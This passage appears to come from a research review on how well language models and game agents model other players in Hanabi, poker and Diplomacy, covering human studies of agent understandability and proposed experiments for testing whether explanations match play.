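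Llama's explanation has a similar problem. When it was free to ignore the shortlist, it rejected the advice to wait in 90% of trials. In one reply, it explained that Alice's hint was "a direct play signal". But the hint was the same in every version of the test, and Llama usually waited when there was no shortlist, so the hint cannot explain the change. Something about the optional advice made Llama play the card much more often.

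Sun and colleagues added several sentences to the shortlist to explain why waiting was correct. Llama then did not follow the advice in two of five trials, down from four of five. Such a small difference could easily be chance.

The graph helped less in complete games. Llama's average score rose from 3.4 to 4.5 points, but with ten games per version the difference was not statistically significant. Its games did last 61% longer with the graph. In five-player games, the most detailed graph lowered Gemini Flash's average from 3.3 to 1.7. The highest average, 6.4, came from giving the models a set of shared conventions, but that version played only five games. Another version with conventions, which also tracked what partners knew, averaged 3.9 over twelve games.

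### When accurate beliefs still lose points

Beaumaster and Schrater separated the two kinds of theory of mind by using a different program for each. Language models read the first two rounds of 250 four-player Hanabi games and identified the dialect each player used. A hand-written program then chose the hints using the models' answers, but not their own moves or reasons.

A cautious version of the program, which gave only hints that were safe in both dialects, averaged between 11.1 and 13.2 points. With the correct dialects, the program averaged between 18.3 and 20.0. A wrong dialect could lead a partner to play a card they should have kept.

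How accurate the beliefs have to be depends on what a mistake costs. If acting on a correct belief gains one unit and acting on a wrong one loses c units, acting is worthwhile when the accuracy is above:

c / (1 + c)

In simulations with independent errors, the break-even accuracy was 62% when the team had five lives and 84.5% when it had one. By this formula, with five lives the harm from a mistake was about 1.6 times the benefit of a correct belief, and with one life it was about 5.5 times.

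The number of mistakes also matters less if the players make different ones, because any of a player's three teammates could save an important card with a hint. The table shows how often three copies of the same model all misread a player who had received a hint, and how often they would if their errors were independent.

| Model | Accuracy | All three wrong | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
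| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.6% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |

The better models made far fewer errors, but copies of the same model tended to make the same ones. With two lives, a team of four players, each run by a copy of Sonnet 5.5, scored less than the cautious program, even though the model's accuracy was above the level needed to break even if errors were independent. Reasoning for longer did not help. At its maximum effort setting, Opus 5.5 wrote 13 times as much and was no more accurate about players who had received hints.

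About a quarter of the players had received no hint, so the record contained no evidence about their dialect. Opus 5.5 still answered "A" for these players 89% of the time. When Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the definitions of the two dialects, the models mostly kept the same letter as their default answer. As with Llama's choices in the repeated games, an irrelevant label affected the answer. If a model had justified one of these answers by describing how the player behaved, the justification would have been false even when the answer was right.

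### Matching poker analysis to bets

Results in full hold'em poker measure how well language models play, but not whether their bets follow from their analysis. In the *PokerSkill* experiments, language models lost to GTO Wizard whether or not they were given expert rules. They may have lost because they analysed the hands badly or because they didn't act on good analysis.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated strategy matches its moves by asking how often it makes a particular move, then counting. Suppose a model says that it bets the jack in Kuhn poker one time in three. If it follows that strategy, it should bet between about 24 and 43 times when given the same position 100 times. If it bets 80 times, its statement is wrong, and researchers can tell without examining its activations.

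Researchers can check a model's claim that it mixes its bets against its moves only if its replies can vary. The open models in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* ran at temperature zero, a setting that always selects the most probable reply. A model that says it is mixing its bets will then make the same bet every time it faces the same situation. Researchers would have to compare its statement with the probabilities it assigns to each action before the selection.

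Even if the stated frequency is accurate, the reason given for it may not be. To test the reason, researchers could stop the model after it has written its analysis, change one claim and let it continue. For example, a model with the queen in Kuhn poker might face a bet, write that the opponent has the jack 10% of the time, and fold. If researchers change the figure to 50%, the model should call. If it folds the queen as often as before, its estimate of the opponent's card probably did not cause the fold. As with edits to activations, researchers should also check that the model's decisions with other cards stay the same.

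## What human partners understand of an agent's play

A person who plays Hanabi with an agent usually has to work out its reasons from its moves. Researchers have studied how well people do this by comparing game scores and by asking people to rate their partners. These measures can give different results, because feeling that one understands an agent, predicting its next move and playing well with it are different things. For example, a player may correctly predict that the agent is about to discard an important card but have no hint token left to prevent it.

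### Choosing hints for their effect on a person

*An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017) describes an agent built around two of the philosopher H. P. Grice's rules of conversation: remarks should be relevant and unambiguous. A Hanabi player who expects a partner to follow these rules will assume that a hint is about something the player can do now with the cards it points to.

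This agent, Intentional, chooses a hint in four steps:

1. **Label the person's cards.** A card that fits on a stack now gets the label "play", and a card that can no longer help gets "discard". If another copy of the card remains, the label is "may discard". All other cards get "keep".
2. **Predict the response to each hint.** If a card the hint points to could be playable, given what the person knows, the program predicts that they will play it. If the card can't be playable but could be safe to lose, the program predicts a discard. It predicts that the person will keep the cards the hint does not point to.
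3. **Reject harmful hints.** The program rules out any hint that would make the person play a card without the label "play", or discard a card labelled "play" or "keep".
4. **Score the remaining hints.** A correct play earns 3 points, discarding a useless card earns 2, and discarding a card with another copy earns 1. The program gives the hint with the highest total.

Suppose that the red and blue stacks have reached 1 and the others are empty. The person holds a red 2, a red 1, a green 4, a blue 4 and a yellow 3, and has received no hints about them.

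| Hint | Cards it points to | Predicted response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Red 2 | Play | 3 points |
| 4 | Green 4, blue 4 | Discard | 2 points |
| 3 | Yellow 3 | Discard | 1 point |
| Red | Red 2, red 1 | Play | Rejected, because the red 1 does not fit |
| 1 | Red 1 | Play | Rejected |
| Green, blue or yellow | One unplayable card | Play | Rejected |

The program gives the hint "2". From the hint alone, the person knows only that the card is one of five 2s, two of which could be played. But a person who knows how the program chooses hints can be sure the card is playable, because the program would otherwise have rejected the hint. We can also explain why the program did not choose "red", which might have led the person to play the red 1.

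For comparison, Eger and colleagues used the agent Outer, which gives hints simply to increase its partner's knowledge. If a person holds four red cards and none of them is playable, they learn a lot about their hand from the hint "red". But Eger and colleagues note that the person is likely to conclude that one of the cards is playable, perhaps from the order in which they drew them.

In an experiment with 224 people and 1,211 games, players scored significantly higher with Intentional than with the earlier design. The experimenters drew the partner at random for every game, so differences between the groups of people are unlikely to explain the result. However, Intentional also chooses its discards differently, picking the card whose loss would lower the score least on average, so the higher scores may not come from its hints alone.

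*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists an average of 15.0 points for Intentional with people and 12.6 with a copy of itself. Intentional probably scores higher with people because they can act on the purpose of its hints, while the program itself plays only cards that are certain to be playable. From their own experience, Eger and colleagues expect two people to score 15 to 20 in their first game together. Eger and colleagues count the cards played even if the team loses all its lives.

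The convention gap calculated from Eger's games is evidence that Intentional's hints helped people choose cards, but it does not show whether those people could have described how the program chose its hints.

### Mistaking an agent for a person

In 2019, Claire Liang, Julia Proft and colleagues, a separate team from the one behind *LLM-HANABI*, tested another agent based on Grice's work. Their agent used implicature, what a listener can infer from a speaker's choice of words beyond their literal meaning. Fukushima and colleagues report that 41% of people paired with this agent thought their partner was human, compared with 24% for a baseline that chose hints by entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

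The study collected 246 completed surveys. If equal numbers of people played with each agent, the 95% interval for the 17-point difference is about 5 to 29 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

This result does not directly measure understanding, because people can recognise a style of play as human without being able to predict it. According to Siu and colleagues, it was the only significant result Liang's team reported from its survey questions. The agent averaged about 15 points with people, roughly the same as Intentional.

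### A rule-based and a learned partner

Siu and colleagues compared two stronger agents, SmartBot and an Other-Play agent. SmartBot is the rule-based program that assumes its partners follow the same rules it does. The Other-Play agent was also trained to predict whether its own cards were playable or discardable. The researchers expected people to prefer the Other-Play agent and play better with it, because its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

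Each of the 29 participants played a practice game and then three games with each of two agents. They did not know which agent they were playing with, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. After every game, participants rated 12 statements from 1 to 7, including "I understand the agent's intentions" and "I do not trust the agent". At the end, they compared the two agents directly on eight questions.

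Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.71), so the results did not support the expected advantage for the Other-Play agent. However, the sample was small and the decks varied, so people may still have played better with one agent than the other.

The final comparison significantly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. Participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable, a better player and better at understanding the game. Opinions were split on the eighth question, about mental workload.

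Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far more with the other agent. The table gives four participants' total scores over three games, out of a possible 75.

| Participant | With Other-Play | With SmartBot | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 54 | SmartBot |
| 6 | 57 | 28 | SmartBot, as strongly as possible |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | SmartBot, as strongly as possible |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | SmartBot, as strongly as possible |

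Siu and colleagues singled out these participants for their high scores, so the participants are not typical. But they do show that a person may not want to play with an agent again even after a good result.

After each game, the ten less experienced participants rated the agents similarly, but the 19 more experienced participants rated the Other-Play agent much lower for teamwork, comfort and how well they and the agent understood each other. A follow-up comparison of the two groups treated each person's three ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The main analysis accounted for repeated ratings from the same person and still found that experience affected the ratings.

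The results for trust were less consistent. Trust differed between the agents in the final comparison, but ratings of the distrust statement after each game did not vary significantly with either the agent or experience. Asking people to choose between two partners may have revealed a small difference that did not show up in separate ratings.

### Why people preferred SmartBot

Some participants' comments suggest that they disliked the Other-Play agent because it did not act on their hints. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Another, who was giving up on teamwork, said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." Siu and colleagues found that participants often reported low mental workload because of such frustration, so a low rating did not always reflect well on the agent.

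They also point out that Other-Play assumes partners who have prepared for unfamiliar teammates in the same way. People instead often agree on conventions before a game and discuss their mistakes afterwards, but the participants could do neither with the agent. A person would also need many games to work out any private codes that Other-Play had not removed.

Many conventions go unstated even between people. In 2023, Sidji and colleagues catalogued human Hanabi conventions in a qualitative study. Eger's agent relies on the common expectations that a hint is useful now and that a player should act on the cards it points to. Other conventions vary from group to group. Expert players may agree to play the leftmost card whenever a hint leaves several equivalent choices. Eger and colleagues found no universal rule, so their agent assumes that people choose arbitrarily.

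Experienced players may react more strongly when a partner breaks these expectations. Siu and colleagues cite a theory that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner would make harder. As support, they note that experience correlated significantly with score in games with SmartBot (0.25) but not in games with Other-Play (0.19). The two correlations are close, so this is weak evidence of a difference.

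The experiment did not directly test any of these explanations. Siu and colleagues suggest adding a filter that stops a learned agent from making obvious mistakes. If people played with the same agent with and without the filter, researchers could see how much of the dislike came from those mistakes, because the agent's other habits would stay the same.

### Which measurements predict preference

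Scores are only weakly related to how people feel about the play. In Siu's study, ratings of how well the team was playing correlated with the score at about 0.28, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Ratings of the agent's own play did not correlate significantly with the score.

Visible mistakes may predict people's preference for an agent better than its cross-play score does. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave lower ratings to Hanabi agents that made dominated moves, meaning moves that lose a playable card or a life. Two agents can have the same average score even if one makes more of these mistakes, because it can compensate with strong play elsewhere. One possible measure is how often an agent discards a card just after a person has marked it as playable.

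Such a measure would still need to be tested on new agents. Counting mistakes after people have expressed a preference can suggest a reason for that preference, but the agents' play may also differ in many other ways.

### Scales for cooperation and teamwork

Attig and colleagues developed two questionnaires for comparing partners. On the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, participants rate whether a partner seems capable of cooperating, for example by making its aims clear and behaving predictably. On the Teaming Perception Scale, they rate the team as a whole, their own contribution and the partner's contribution. Both use ratings from 1 to 6.

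Three studies with 409 people tested the questionnaires. In one of them, 94 students each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with the rule-based agent Piers and two with a Rainbow agent that had learned by playing with Piers. The table gives the average ratings.

| Rating | Human partner | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
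| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Rainbow's score on the cooperativity scale was clearly different from those of the other partners. The gap between Piers and human partners was small but statistically significant. On the predictability item, Piers and human partners both averaged 3.7, while Rainbow averaged 2.3. People therefore rated Piers, a rule-based program, about as predictable as a human partner, although the study did not test this by asking them to predict its moves.

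After the games, but before giving their ratings, students learned whether each partner was a person or a program. This could have raised the ratings of human partners, but it can't explain the gap between Piers and Rainbow, because students knew both were programs.

People may have rated Rainbow low because it played poorly with them, rather than because they found it hard to understand. Agents trained with only one partner often play badly with others. In the Hanabi games, perceived cooperativity correlated with the partner's perceived competence at 0.67 to 0.84. Attig and colleagues recommend that future studies check the ratings against objective results such as scores and error rates.

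People rated their own contribution about the same whichever partner they had. With Rainbow, people who considered the agent less competent tended to rate themselves higher. Attig and colleagues suggest that people may generally see themselves as cooperative, and that Hanabi gives them little opportunity to be uncooperative. To learn whether a person adapted to an agent, researchers should therefore look at the person's moves as well as their ratings.

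The cooperativity scale at first included an item on whether the partner could tell that the two players had different approaches. The team dropped it, partly because participants were less confident in answering it. The item is close to a question about the partner's theory of mind, and a person may have no good way to judge that from two games.

### Feeling, prediction and performance

Eger's main result is about how well people play with an agent, and Liang's 41% is about whether the agent seems human. Siu and colleagues measured both scores and the feeling of understanding, while the Hanabi results from Attig and colleagues cover only feelings. None of these results comes from asking people to predict an agent's next move and checking their answers.

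Participants in Siu's study felt they understood SmartBot better but did not score significantly higher with it. They may have predicted its moves accurately without finding a way to use those predictions, or they may have overestimated their understanding. Asking participants to predict SmartBot's moves would help distinguish these possibilities.

Testing whether people can predict an agent's moves is harder in Hanabi than in a game where everything is visible, because the agent's hints depend on the cards in the person's hand, which the person cannot see during the game. Researchers could instead show people recorded positions with both hands face up and ask which hint the agent gave.

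### Explanations tested in Diplomacy

None of these Hanabi experiments gave people explanations of the agent's individual moves. Hu and Sadigh's test came closest, with people who had read an agent's instruction scoring much higher than people who had not. The matches against DeepStack, Libratus and Ataraxos measured how well the programs played, not whether an explanation helped their opponents.

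Orner and colleagues tested explanations on people who knew the rules of Diplomacy. The study used a version without conversation, in which players can show friendship or hostility only through their moves. All the pieces are visible, but players choose their moves at the same time, so they must anticipate what the others will do.

Participants saw a position and two possible strategies, and rated how willing they were to choose each one. They then saw an explanation and answered again. The team compared three kinds:

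- the other players' most likely moves
- the expected result for every player, together with which players' interests were aligned
- both of these combined.

The results cover 23 of the 26 people recruited, except on the question about understanding, which covers 22. The table shows the share of participants whose ratings changed in the intended direction.

| Change after the explanation | Likely moves | Results and interests | Combined |
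|---|---|---|---|
| More willing to choose the stronger strategy | 57% | 65% | 65% |
| Less willing to choose the weaker strategy | 52% | 43% | 57% |
| Greater reported understanding of the effects on friends and enemies | 23% | 36% | 41% |

All these changes were statistically significant except the 23%. Participants also rated the combined explanation highest on every quality except simplicity.

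The study does not show how much of the change came from the explanations. No group answered twice without one, so some people may have changed their minds simply by thinking about the position again. The team also changed the instructions after the explanation, telling participants to choose the better strategy against these particular agents.

When an explanation includes expected results, a participant could choose the strategy with the higher number without understanding why it was higher. The same kind of simulation produces those numbers and determines which strategy counts as better. The explanation that shows only the likely moves reveals the answer less directly, yet 57% of participants became more willing to choose the stronger strategy.

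Orner and colleagues also designed a game called Communicate Out of Prison. Three players suspected of a robbery exchange private messages, then each declares whether the others are guilty. Two players can escape punishment by protecting each other and blaming the third. The game has hidden information because players cannot read all the messages, but the team tested its explanations on GPT-4, not on people.

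GPT-4 chose the better of two messages 92% of the time with explanations and 47% of the time without them. Without explanations, it picked whichever message came first in 291 of 300 trials, so it was not choosing at random. Explanations largely overcame this habit, but people may not have it.

Explaining a move during a game of Hanabi, poker or Stratego can reveal information that the rules hide, whereas a Diplomacy position can be explained without doing so. In Hanabi, an agent that said "I named your 2 because it is red and fits on the stack" would reveal the card's colour. A poker or Stratego program that explained a bluff during the game would reveal its hand or its piece's rank. For a fair test in these three games, researchers have to give explanations after the game or describe only the general strategy.

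### Separating explanation from practice

People also improve with practice. In Siu's experiment, scores were significantly higher in the second set of three games than in the first, whichever agent people played with first. If people played three games, read explanations and then played three more, a higher score would not show that the explanations had helped.

A better trial could use Intentional, because its actual reason for every hint is known. It would have four stages:

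1. Everyone plays three games with Intentional and predicts its hints in a set of recorded positions.
2. Researchers divide the participants at random into three groups, which review the same recorded hints for the same length of time. One group reads the actual reason for each hint, and another reads no reasons. The third reads a plausible but false reason, such as that the hint ruled out the most possible cards.
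3. Everyone plays three more games with Intentional, using new decks that are the same for each group, and receives no further explanations.
4. Everyone predicts hints in new positions and rates how well they understand the agent.

The effect of the explanation on the score is:

(change with actual reasons) − (change with no reasons)

If the group given actual reasons improved from 12 points to 17, while the group given none improved from 12 to 15, the explanation would have added 2 points. The other 3 would have come from practice and from reviewing the hints. Researchers could make the same calculation for the predictions and the ratings.

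Giving one group false reasons would test whether people learn from the content of an explanation or just feel that they understand the agent better because they were given one. If both groups with reasons felt that they understood the agent, but only those with the actual reasons predicted its hints more accurately, the false reasons would have convinced people without helping them predict the hints.

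The prediction questions should use positions where the two explanations lead to different hints. In the earlier example, Intentional gives the hint "2". Before any hint, each of the person's five cards has 25 possible identities, for a total of 125. The hint "2" applies to one card and leaves 85 possibilities. "Red" and "4" each apply to two cards and leave 70, so someone who believed the false reason would predict one of those instead.

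A trial that measured only scores would have to be large. In Hu and Sadigh's test, the scores of people who had read the instruction had a standard deviation of about 7 points. With that much variation and one test game per person, researchers would need about 190 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect. More games per person would reduce this number, but human trials take time. Siu's sessions lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours, and Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues say in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) that the difficulty of human evaluation has limited Hanabi's use in this research. Prediction questions should be more efficient, because each person can answer dozens of them and everyone can see the same positions.

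The participants could also play a final game with Outer, without knowing that their partner had changed. If the explanations had made them better at Hanabi in general, they should do better with Outer too. If they had instead learned how Intentional chooses its hints, they should play more of the cards that Outer gives hints about and lose more lives.
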